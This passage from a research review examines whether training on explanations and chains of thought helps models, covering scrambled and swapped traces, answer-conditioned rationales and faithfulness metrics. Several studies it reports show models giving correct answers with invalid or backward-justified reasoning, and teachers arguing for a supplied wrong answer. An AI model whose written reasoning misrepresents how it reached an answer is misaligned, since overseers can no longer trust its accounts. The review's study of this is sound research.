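Negative scores don't show that generated explanations lack useful content, because the scoring model had never learned when to discount an explanation. Training the classifier on generated explanations would be a fairer test, and Hase and colleagues did this for their two-model design in reasoning mode. They still found no significant change in accuracy with any of their four designs. The largest changes were drops of 0.47 points on SNLI and 2.10 on CommonsenseQA. They also used human explanations purely to raise accuracy,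 for example by training a model to fill in masked words, and again found no significant gain. They suggest that models may rely mainly on the leaked label and make little use of the rest of the explanation.

In Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiments, the self-rationalizing model was also less accurate than a T5 trained only on labels, by 0.14 points on e-SNLI, 4.32 on CoS-E 1.0 and 6.14 on CoS-E 1.11. All of these results come from small models from 2020 and 2021 on two kinds of task, natural language inference and commonsense questions.

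### A task that explanations do help with

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, designed an artificial task to find out when explanations help. They never gave a model the explanation of the example it was working on. Instead, a second model searched the training set for explanations of other examples that might be relevant. Human explanations can leak the label, so a researcher who supplies them at test time could mistake the benefit of human labelling for a better model.

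Each input in the task is a sequence of 20 integers. The first is an index that stands for four other integers, and the second indicates which two of the four to compare. For example, index 962 stands for 80, 40, 17 and 27. If the second integer is 1, the label depends on whether the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. If it is 2, the comparison is between 17s and 27s. The explanation lists the index and its four integers, so it identifies what to count without revealing the result.

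With 5,000 training sequences and 500 indexes, the language model RoBERTa was about 62% accurate without explanations and over 98% accurate with retrieved ones. Training on ten times as many sequences without explanations raised accuracy only to 87.11%. The content of the explanations clearly helped, since the model had too few examples of each index to work out the rule without them. When there were few indexes and many sequences for each, RoBERTa did just as well without explanations telling it what to count.

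The model also needed the index in the input to find relevant explanations. Without it, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. Simpler explanations that listed only the two integers to count lowered accuracy to about 75%, although a person would probably find them clearer. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as people do. RoBERTa may not have distinguished the two integers from the sequence itself.

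Retrieved explanations did not improve performance on e-SNLI or on TACRED and SemEval, two datasets about relationships between people or things named in a text. Hase and Bansal conclude that these datasets fail to meet at least one of six conditions they identified with the artificial task. For e-SNLI, the model may have already learned the information in the explanations, which are typically statements like "Not all babies are blonde."

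### Scrambled explanations for small models

Later experiments found gains in accuracy, but these did not always depend on readable explanations. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) studied distillation, in which a small student model trains on text from a larger teacher. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was given the gold label before it generated an explanation. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, and the tasks were multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA and QuaRel.

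The explanation came either before or after the label in the training text. A student model trained with the label first can stop once it has answered, so the explanation can help only by changing what the model learns during training. The table shows percentage accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.11 | 67.77 | 68.53 |
| Explanation, then label | 67.20 | 70.83 | 70.61 |
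| Label, then explanation | 70.92 | 72.56 | 72.64 |
| Shuffled explanation, then label | 34.56 | 19.37 | 25.80 |
| Label, then shuffled explanation | 69.56 | 72.19 | 71.13 |
| Label, then a few key words | 71.30 | 74.82 | 73.85 |

Student models did best when the label came before the explanation, and shuffling the explanation made little difference in that setup. The benefit can't have come from following an argument, because the shuffled text contained none. It can't have come from a leaked label either, because the student produced the label before it reached the explanation.

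The choice of words did matter. The key words in the last row were chosen with integrated gradients, the attribution method used in RORA, as the most important for the label. Words chosen with Word2Vec, an older method that represents words by the contexts they appear in, gave almost no gain over the label alone. When Wadhwa and colleagues masked random words in explanations that followed the label, the benefit lasted until they had masked more than about 60% of the words. This suggests that students learned associations between words in the question, words in the explanation and the answer, which are a kind of content but much less than a line of reasoning.

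Extra computation explains only part of the gain from training on explanations. When GPT-2 was trained with meaningless placeholder tokens before the label, its accuracy rose as the number of tokens increased to about 11, then levelled off and eventually fell. It never matched the accuracy of GPT-2 trained on real explanations.

The collapse with shuffled explanations before the label may occur because students have to write unpredictable text first and never get to the label. This is a simpler explanation than a need for coherent reasoning. On QuaRel, where each question has two choices, random guessing would score 50%, yet the three students scored 32.88%, 45.28% and 20.52%, so they must often have failed to give a valid answer at all. Wadhwa and colleagues saw a related failure with heavy masking, where students often wrote mask tokens until they reached the length limit.

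An explanation may not lead to the answer even when it is placed before the label. One of the teacher's explanations starts with "The answer is B because", in response to a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster. A student that imitates this explanation states its answer before giving any reason.

### Search records from the wrong maze

Multiple-choice questions about everyday life may not need written reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) chose a task with many steps, finding a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, with a trace before each solution. A trace is a chain of thought in a fixed format, here a record of the steps taken by the A* search algorithm.

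A* explores the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to that cell and $h(n)$ is its horizontal distance to the goal plus its vertical distance. The trace lists each cell when A* adds it to the cells it might explore and again when A* explores it. A program can replay this record and detect any illegal step, such as exploring a wall.

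To test whether the content of the traces mattered, the researchers randomly swapped traces between mazes. Each training example kept the correct path for its own maze, but the trace before it described a search of another maze with a different start and goal. The table shows the percentage of new mazes for which each model found a valid path. The first three types of maze have no loops, and the last two can have them.

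| Training mazes | Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

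Training on traces helped greatly, even when the traces described the wrong maze. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as those trained on correct traces on familiar Wilson mazes and much better on familiar Searchformer mazes. They also did better on most unfamiliar types, although no model trained on Wilson mazes could solve more than a few mazes with loops. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a language model that already had general training.

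They also varied the share of swapped traces in a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped a few traces, then recovered as the share approached 100%, where it matched or exceeded accuracy with correct traces. They take this as a sign that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. But swapping keeps the format and typical length of a trace, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models benefited from the format or from the extra computation.

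### Arithmetic problems that need the right steps

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tried the same swap on school-style arithmetic and got a very different result. They used iGSM, which generates word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23.

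In one problem, the task is to find how many organs there are in a salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, or 21. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in a salt marsh, so also 21. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 16 organs, and the answer is 21 × 16 = 14. Because any product with a zero factor is zero, a model that always answered 0 would be right on about 15% of problems.

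Besides swapping traces, the researchers shuffled the first part of each trace, leaving the remaining sentences intact. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
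| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Puduppully and colleagues emphasise that the model trained on swapped traces still answers about 82% of problems correctly within the training range. That is much less impressive given that the model trained on no traces scored 87.6%. Most test problems in that range were short, and both models solved nearly all of those with up to four operations. At 11 operations, the model trained on swapped traces was right 29.7% of the time, the one trained on no traces 48.9%, and the one trained on correct traces 100%. Beyond the training range, only the models trained on correct or lightly shuffled traces did much better than always answering 0.

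This is strong evidence that content can matter. The swapped traces had the right format, and one set also had the right number of operations, but neither set helped. The shuffling results show that a trace can contain errors and still be useful. No trace from the model in the 10% row was valid, because each one began with a scrambled block, but most of the derivation was intact. Shuffling 30% of the sentences hurt performance substantially, but at 15 operations that model was still far ahead of the one with no traces.

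Swapped traces work for mazes and fail for arithmetic, perhaps because arithmetic depends more on sequential calculation. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar mazes had a new structure within the same grid, whereas the harder arithmetic problems needed more steps in sequence. A model can do only a limited amount of sequential calculation before it writes something down, so it may need to write correct intermediate results. Puduppully and colleagues also describe a study by Pfau and colleagues (2024), who replaced chains of thought with repeated filler. Accuracy fell only slightly on a task that a model can work through in parallel, but filler did not seem to replace step-by-step reasoning. This explanation remains a hypothesis because nobody has yet shown that the maze models search in parallel.

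### Right answers with invalid steps

A model trained only on valid traces did not always write valid ones. Puduppully and colleagues checked the traces that accompanied its correct answers.

| Operations | Correct answers | Share with an invalid trace | Share of those traces with no error in form or arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% | 51.2% |

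On problems with 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces would pass a check of their notation and sums. Their errors can be found only by comparing the trace with the problem, and usually a step has used the wrong quantity. In the manatee problem, a trace might add the number of manatees in a marsh to the number of ilea in a manatee, when it should add salivary glands to ilea. The manatee and gland counts are both 21, so the sum is still 16 and the answer is still right.

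Coincidences like this account for many of the invalid traces. Of the 384 invalid traces at 23 operations that had no error in form or arithmetic, 234 had a wrong quantity or a wrong step that produced the right value, and another 119 had a wrong value that was later multiplied by zero. A model that relied completely on its written steps would still have reached the right answer in these cases, so the 31.6% doesn't show that the model ignored its trace. The researchers say they did not measure faithfulness. The result does show that a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct derivation, especially on problems harder than those in training.

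The maze models had the same weakness. In an experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes and correct traces, 87.9% of valid paths came with a valid trace when the search had a familiar length, compared with 51.8% for the longest searches. Puduppully and colleagues also describe a question-answering study by Bhambri and colleagues (2026), in which correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. Training on incorrect traces did not necessarily reduce accuracy in that study.

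Apparent planning can also be a habit that a model picked up from its training traces. Earlier work on iGSM took models' short solutions as evidence that they planned which quantities to calculate, but the traces used to train those models never contained an unnecessary step. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, the share of its own traces without unnecessary steps fell from 99.9% to 40.2% on 15-operation problems.

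Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between correct answers and valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues used it to train their maze models further. The model trained on Searchformer mazes with correct traces then solved 89.1% of new mazes of that type, up from 56.2%, but the share of its valid paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on Wilson mazes, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and that share stayed at about 97% to 98%.

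## What does a model learn from explanations written with the answer in view?

A correct answer is even weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the writer of the explanation knew the answer before starting. Developers often train models on such explanations, because a model that has seen the answer can write an explanation for a problem it couldn't solve without it.

### Showing the answer when sampling fails

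The best-known version of this practice is *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). For CommonsenseQA, the researchers gave GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, ten questions with worked explanations as examples. GPT-J then wrote an explanation and an answer for every question in the training set. The researchers kept the explanations that ended in the gold answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model.

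A model in this loop would otherwise learn nothing from the questions it keeps getting wrong, so Zelikman and colleagues added a step they call rationalization. For those questions, they put the answer in the prompt and asked for an explanation in the same style as before. One of their examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked "CORRECT". If the new explanation ended in the correct answer, they added it to the training set without the hint. The model therefore trains to produce, from the question alone, an explanation that was written with the answer in view.

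Rationalization raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%. A GPT-J trained only on answers reached 60.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy barely changed, from 10.1% to 10.7%, and rationalization supplied only 0.5% of the training problems. Rationalization also sped up learning on addition. The model learned sums of several lengths at once, rather than having to get good at one length before it made progress on the next.

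Zelikman and colleagues also tried to solve more problems by making the model's sampling more random. This produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. They warned that tasks with only two answers have a similar problem, because a model will often guess correctly and write a poor explanation. They did not resolve how to filter out bad reasoning.

### Why a correctness filter misses the difference

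Let $x$ be a question, $y$ its gold answer and $r$ a chain of thought. An answer-blind writer samples from $p(r \mid x)$. Keeping only the chains that end in $y$ leaves samples from

$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

A chain's share of the filtered set therefore depends on how likely the model was to write it and how likely it was to lead to the answer. A model prompted with the answer $y$ samples from a different distribution, $q(r \mid x, y)$. Zelikman and colleagues write this distribution as $p(r \mid x, y)$ too, but a prompted model won't necessarily produce chains in the proportions given by the formula.

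In an invented example, a model writes a careful derivation 30% of the time and a guess followed by some justification 70% of the time. The derivations are right 90% of the time and the guesses 10%. If the model writes 100 chains without seeing the answer, a filter that keeps only chains with correct answers retains 27 derivations and 7 guesses, so 79% of the training set consists of derivations. If the model sees the answer and writes the same mixture, but every chain ends correctly, the filter keeps all 100, and only 30% are derivations.

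The filter compares the chain's final answer with the gold answer. This helps detect bad reasoning only if bad reasoning tends to produce wrong answers, but a writer who can copy the gold answer can pass without good reasoning.

### One generator, one filter, 935 problems

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how much it matters whether the model writing the training chains sees the answer. They used the language model Qwen3-8B both to write the chains and as the student. For each mathematics problem, it wrote two answer-blind chains, given an ordinary instruction to solve the problem, and two answer-conditioned chains, given the gold answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept the first correct chain of each kind and discarded problems that lacked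 either, which left 935 problems. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind chains and another on the answer-conditioned chains, with the same settings.

The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The gaps come from unrounded averages.

| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
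| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and mathematics) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad problems) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Before any of this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on its own answer-blind chains therefore left its score unchanged, while training on its answer-conditioned chains lowered it substantially, even though every chain in both sets was correct. The gap between the two trained models was zero on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 20.1 points on the two hardest levels combined.

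The answer-conditioned chains were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so the student trained on them might just have had less to learn from. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut the answer-blind chains to the length of their counterparts, kept the correct answers, and trained a new student on them. It scored 95.0%, so length doesn't explain the gap.

They found a similar effect for programming, where the writer saw a reference solution and the filter kept only chains whose code passed the tests. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, the answer-blind student passed 68.3% and the answer-conditioned student 58.8%. The gap's size is less certain, since it ranged from 5.3 to 11.9 points across three runs.

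### Stating the answer first

The two sets of chains differ most visibly in where the answer first appears. Let $\text{pos}(c)$ be the position of the first mention of the gold answer in a chain $c$, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. The answer-first rate of a set of chains $C$ is the share that mention the answer in the first fifth:

$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{1}[\text{pos}(c) < 0.2].$$

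The rate was 26.6% for the answer-blind chains and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. The answer-blind rate is well above zero, presumably because a number can turn up early for other reasons. If the answer is 2, for example, the first few lines may contain an unrelated 2.

The students showed the same difference when they solved MATH-500 with no answer in view. The answer-first rate, now measured against each student's own final answer, was 36.5% for the answer-blind student and 48.7% for the answer-conditioned one. The original model's rate was 38.7%. On the 387 problems that all three solved, the rate was 35.8% for the answer-blind student and 45.2% for the answer-conditioned one.

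Length explains part of this transfer. The answer-conditioned student's chains were about 29% longer, so the first fifth of each chain had more room for a mention. When Lee and colleagues instead counted mentions within a fixed number of characters, the gap narrowed to between 2.3 and 4.4 points, so the student did pick up the habit, but the effect is smaller than in the headline rates.

The student trained on explanations written with the answer in view surprisingly wrote long chains, even though it had trained on short ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that it never learned how to work towards an unknown answer, so it kept writing without settling on one. It failed to give an answer within the length limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. On problems where both students gave an answer, it was still 9.5 points less accurate.

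### Which part of the data does the damage?

Lee and colleagues next divided the 935 answer-conditioned chains into 438 that mention the answer in the first fifth and 497 that don't, and trained a student on each group. One group's problems might be easier, so they also trained students on the answer-blind chains for the same two sets of problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Training problems | Answer-blind chains | Answer-conditioned chains | Loss |
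|---|---|---|---|
| 438 whose answer-conditioned chain mentions the answer early | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| The other 497 | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

By these figures, the early chains lowered scores by 21.2 points more than the others did (29.8 minus 8.6). Lee and colleagues report this difference-in-differences as 16.9 points because they average over three training runs, while the table shows only one. In the three runs, students trained on the later-answer chains beat those trained on the early ones by 22.0, 13.2 and 18.0 points, an average of 17.7. Subtracting the 0.8-point difference between the two answer-blind students gives 16.9. This is the better estimate, because the run in the table showed the largest effect of the three.

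Lee and colleagues also deleted the line that first states the answer from each of the 438 early chains, typically about 1.4% of the text. The student trained on the edited chains scored 88.8%, up from 64.2%. This suggests that the student learns from the unedited chains to announce an answer before working one out, and that the rest of each chain is mostly usable. Lee and colleagues instead describe the chains as backward justifications and the early statement as a symptom, but if the whole chain were at fault, deleting one line shouldn't repair most of the damage.

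The wording of the instruction mattered more than whether the prompt included the answer. Lee and colleagues kept the gold answer in the prompt and changed the instruction.

| Prompt for the writer | Student's accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Answer shown, with a request for reasoning that arrives at it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end | 90.7 |
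| Answer shown, with a neutral instruction called "final-check" | 93.7 |
| Answer shown, with a neutral instruction called "out-of-band" | 94.3 |
| No answer shown | 95.1 |

The instruction to derive first recovered 11.8 of the 16.2 lost points, and the answer-first rate of its chains fell to 36.0%. Under the neutral instructions, seeing the answer lowered the score by only about a point. The drop may be nearer 2 points, because the researchers trained the students in those two rows with a slightly different setup, under which an answer-blind student scored 96.2% in one run.

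### Where the penalty is large and where it disappears

The penalty varied across models. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight reasoning models from four families, each trained on its own chains, and measured how much each model's answer-first rate rose when it could see the answer. The rate did not rise for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose penalty on MATH-500 was 1.2 points. It rose 26.2 points for Qwen3-1.7B, which had a penalty of 29.8 points. Across the eight models, the correlation between the rise and the penalty was 0.96. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, the researchers predicted a penalty of 17.4 points before training any students, and the actual penalty was 17.6.

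A developer could use this measure to check a writer on a small sample before paying for any training. The evidence is still thin, since six of the eight penalties come from single runs. Lee and colleagues also left out the model with the largest rise, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students scored below 5%.

Answer-conditioned chains also hurt students from a different model family than the writer. A Qwen3-8B student scored 14.8 points lower when trained on answer-conditioned chains from Llama-Nemotron-8B than when trained on answer-blind chains from the same writer. With chains from GLM-Z1-9B, the gap was 10.2 points.

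On multiple-choice tests, the penalty disappeared. The answer-blind and answer-conditioned students scored 54.8% and 54.0% on MMLU, and 37.6% and 40.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that choosing an option takes little derivation. That seems right for much of MMLU but less convincing for GPQA-Diamond, where many questions need several steps. The list of options may matter more, because a student that settles on an answer too early can still pick one of the four. Subject matter alone can't explain the result, since the penalty was 10.2 points on Minerva's science and mathematics problems.

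### A "ground truth" that the student cannot see

A writer that is shown the answer can also mention the answer key itself, and a student model may copy the phrase. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, found this in a small medical model. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the teacher, read 18,388 case reports together with the correct diagnoses and wrote a chain of thought for each. A 1.5-billion-parameter student learned to produce the chain of thought and the diagnosis from the case report alone.

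In one case, an 18-year-old had mild facial weakness, tired leg muscles and a slightly raised level of a muscle enzyme. The teacher went through these signs and then wrote, "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy", adding that this diagnosis fitted everything in the report. The student trained on many such sentences. On 2,000 new cases, without access to the diagnosis, it wrote a "ground truth is" phrase 33.9% of the time, and 89.1% of those phrases named the wrong disease. When the phrase named the wrong disease, the student gave that disease as its final diagnosis 74.5% of the time.

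Singh and colleagues trained a second student on the same chains after deleting these phrases with a pattern-matching rule. This student produced such a phrase in only 3 of the 2,000 cases. Its accuracy was 0.196, compared with 0.172 for the unfiltered student and 0.155 for the teacher when it diagnosed without the answer. The filtered student's lead over both was statistically significant, but the unfiltered student's lead over the teacher was not.

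The next table divides the 2,000 cases by what the unfiltered student wrote, and gives each model's accuracy on them.

| What the unfiltered student wrote | Cases | Unfiltered student | Filtered student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "ground truth" phrase | 1,322 | 0.205 | 0.219 | 0.179 |
| A phrase naming the right disease | 74 | 0.770 | 0.500 | 0.297 |
| A phrase naming the wrong disease | 604 | 0.027 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

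The unfiltered student's accuracy was about 18 points lower on cases with a wrong phrase than on cases with no phrase. The cases with a wrong phrase must have been harder, because the other two models also did worse on them, so the phrase didn't cause the whole gap. The filtered student scored 8 points higher than the unfiltered one on these cases, and that difference is a fairer estimate of the harm.

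The filter also seems to have done some harm. On the 74 cases where the unfiltered student named the right disease, the filtered student was 27 points less accurate. Singh and colleagues warn against attributing this to the removal of a helpful hint, because the group contains only cases where the unfiltered student succeeded. Weighted by the number of cases, the filter added about 2.4 points to overall accuracy where the unfiltered student named the wrong disease, subtracted 1.0 where it named the right one, and added 1.0 on the rest.

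Filtering also made the explanations sound more confident. The unfiltered student wrote an average of 4.53 expressions of uncertainty per response, while the filtered student wrote 2.12 and was still wrong roughly 80% of the time.

The study compares two versions of answer-conditioned training. It has no student trained on answer-blind chains, so it can't show whether giving the teacher the diagnosis helped. Each student comes from a single training run. The scores are also low for the task. A keyword search that finds the most similar training case and copies its diagnosis was right 39.35% of the time, about twice as often as the best model.

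### Giving the teacher a wrong answer

Some newer methods use an answer-conditioned teacher but don't train the student on text the teacher wrote. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes its own chain of thought, and the teacher gives a probability for every possible next word at each point in that text. The teacher is often the same model with the gold answer added to its prompt. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities, so it could learn to prefer words that justify an answer it wasn't given.

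Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, tested how strongly such a teacher depends on the answer it receives. They replaced the gold answer in the teacher's prompt with a wrong answer chosen at random, let the teacher write a full solution, and counted how often it ended with the wrong answer they had supplied. Some matches will happen by chance. If a teacher has accuracy $a$ on questions with $C$ choices, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong choices, the expected rate is

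$$\frac{1 - a}{C - 1}.$$

With an accuracy of 60% and four choices, that is 0.4 divided by 3, or 13.3%.

When its prompt contained a wrong answer, the teacher followed that answer on 59.1% of 44 science questions and 62.5% of 40 biology questions, against chance rates of 13.3% and 14.0%. The teacher that Ma and colleagues propose, which has a learned prefix in its prompt instead of the answer, had rates of 15.9% and 12.5%. Because it never saw the wrong answer, its low rates confirm the chance estimate but don't show that it resists misleading answers.

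This answer-swap probe measures how much the teacher defers to a supplied answer, much as the earlier cue tests did for models in use. The answer supplied during training is correct, so a teacher that defers to it still reaches the correct answer. But if the teacher would often have argued for a wrong answer if given one, its argument is poor evidence for the right one.

Ma and colleagues infer that students inherit the habit, but the probe doesn't test students. Their accuracy results point more to weak teaching than to harm. Averaged over four tasks, the gold-answer teacher raised a small Qwen model from 21.2% to 22.6% and Phi-4-mini from 39.3% to 42.4%. The probe also leaves out mathematics. Ma and colleagues expect the problem to be worst there, because a teacher given only the final number has to invent all the steps leading to it.

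### The case for showing the answer

The original argument for answer-conditioned data is that it covers problems a model can't yet solve. Lee and colleagues' main experiment doesn't test this, because Qwen3-8B had solved all 935 problems without help. They also imitated STaR, adding answer-conditioned chains only for problems on which the answer-blind attempts had failed. The student trained on this mix, 45.8% of which was answer-conditioned, scored 91.2% on MATH-500, compared with 95.2% for one trained on the answer-blind chains alone. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the scores were 90.7% and 92.2%, both far above the 79.6% it had scored before training.

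The extra problems brought no net benefit in either case, whereas Zelikman and colleagues found a gain of 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA. The two findings are compatible because CommonsenseQA is multiple choice, the format in which Lee and colleagues found no penalty, and because GPT-J had much more to learn than a model that already solves 95% of the test. On GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number, Zelikman and colleagues found a gain of only 0.6 points.

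If a model's own reasoning is biased, there is a different argument for showing a teacher the label. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, trained models to judge whether an image makes a message persuasive. Untrained models tended to treat any relevant object as persuasive. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model judged a picture of a kitchen persuasive because it contained a coffee machine, although people had found the picture unpersuasive. If developers collected only such a model's own successful explanations, they would mostly get the same kind of reasoning. A teacher that knows the label is "unpersuasive" has to look for reasons the picture doesn't persuade.

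Lee, Kim and colleagues gave four teachers the image, the message and the label, and asked for explanations from several perspectives, such as the whole scene or particular details. Student models trained on these explanations reached 72.5% to 75.7% balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on persuasive and unpersuasive images. Students trained only on labels reached 72.1% to 74.6%. Training on explanations therefore did not reduce accuracy, and the students could also give reasons. Without any training, the same models scored 52.0% to 61.9% when prompted to reason.

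The researchers ran two checks for after-the-fact justification. First, they had the teachers predict the label and explain it, then compared these explanations with the label-conditioned ones whenever the prediction was right. The average similarity in meaning, measured by a sentence-comparison model, was 91.6%, but two explanations of the same verdict on the same picture are bound to have a lot in common. A second measure, rescaled to account for the similarity between unrelated texts, gave 51.4%. The comparison also excludes the cases where the teacher would have predicted the other label, which is where invented reasons are most likely.

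For the second check, they edited each image to weaken the evidence cited in its explanation. The teacher's confidence in its verdict fell in 74.5% of cases, compared with 53.5% after irrelevant edits. The cited evidence therefore had some bearing on the teachers' judgements, even though they wrote the explanations with the label in view. Lee, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the two checks don't rule out after-the-fact justification, and that the second depends on how well the image editing worked. Their results show that label-conditioned explanations can be serviceable, but not that they are better than the teachers' label-free explanations, because no students were trained on those.

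Ma and colleagues criticize writing explanations with the answer in view, but they relied on it for two of their four datasets. Those datasets had no real explanations, and student models trained on bare answers tended to restate the answer instead of reasoning. The researchers therefore gave a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, the verified answers and asked it to write a faithful derivation of each.

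### When is a repair enough?

There is no reason to show the answer to a model that can solve the problem without it. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, reasoning chains written without the answer were as easy to produce and filter as those written with it, and training on them did not lower the student's accuracy. A stronger model can also write such chains for some of the problems that the student fails.

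When the prompt must include the answer, changing the instruction works better than discarding chains afterwards. On MATH-500, the derive-first instruction gave 90.7% accuracy, and the neutral instructions gave higher accuracy. Dropping chains that mention the answer early gave 86.2% in one run and an average of about 85% over three, and it removed almost half the data.

Instructing the teacher isn't always enough. Singh and colleagues told theirs to save any explicit use of the diagnosis for the end of its reasoning, but it still wrote phrases that revealed it had been given the diagnosis, and the student copied them. Their filter fixed this with little effort because the wording was easy to recognise. It would have missed the same disclosure in other words, and a phrase filter can't catch reasoning that works backwards from the answer without saying so.

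Lee and colleagues tested the instructions only on problems that Qwen3-8B could solve without the answer, so the model could usually derive the solution first when told to. On a problem beyond its ability, it would get stuck partway and have to fill in the remaining steps to reach the answer it had been shown. Developers are most tempted to show the answer on those harder problems, and it is still unknown whether a derive-first instruction helps there.

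## Does training for human-like explanations make them less faithful?

A model trained to match human explanations learns to write like a person defending a correct answer. Its explanations may then look better while the computation behind its answers stays the same. Rewarding a model for human approval carries the same risk, since raters also see only the text, and the crowdworkers in Hase and colleagues' study tended to prefer explanations that leaked the answer.

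Suppose a classifier calls a film review negative because the review names a certain director, and it highlights the director's name as its explanation. People highlighted the word "terrible" instead, so developers train the classifier to produce more human-like highlights. The highlights can become more human-like in three ways. The classifier may start to rely on "terrible", which makes the new highlight faithful. It may highlight "terrible" but keep relying on the director's name, in which case training has replaced a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one. Or developers may adjust the classifier and the highlights together, so that the highlights match the classifier's reasoning better than before, even if neither fully matches what people would choose.

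Developers who train a classifier to give human-like explanations can accidentally make those explanations less faithful. A common approach penalises differences between the classifier's attention weights and the words people highlighted. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) found that a classifier can reduce this penalty by changing the attention in its top layer, and found little evidence that it then relies more on the highlighted words. Other attribution methods may show that it depends on different words.

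### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers have studied this question mostly with extractive explanations, because standard scores exist for both properties. For plausibility, they measure how closely a model's highlights match human ones. For faithfulness, they use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which compare the model's confidence before and after they remove words. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted label after reading the whole text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

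$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the model needs those words, and low sufficiency, because they are enough on their own.

In an invented example, a classifier reads "The acting was terrible and the ending was awful" and gives "negative" a probability of 0.95.

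| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| "terrible" and "awful" | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| "ending" | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

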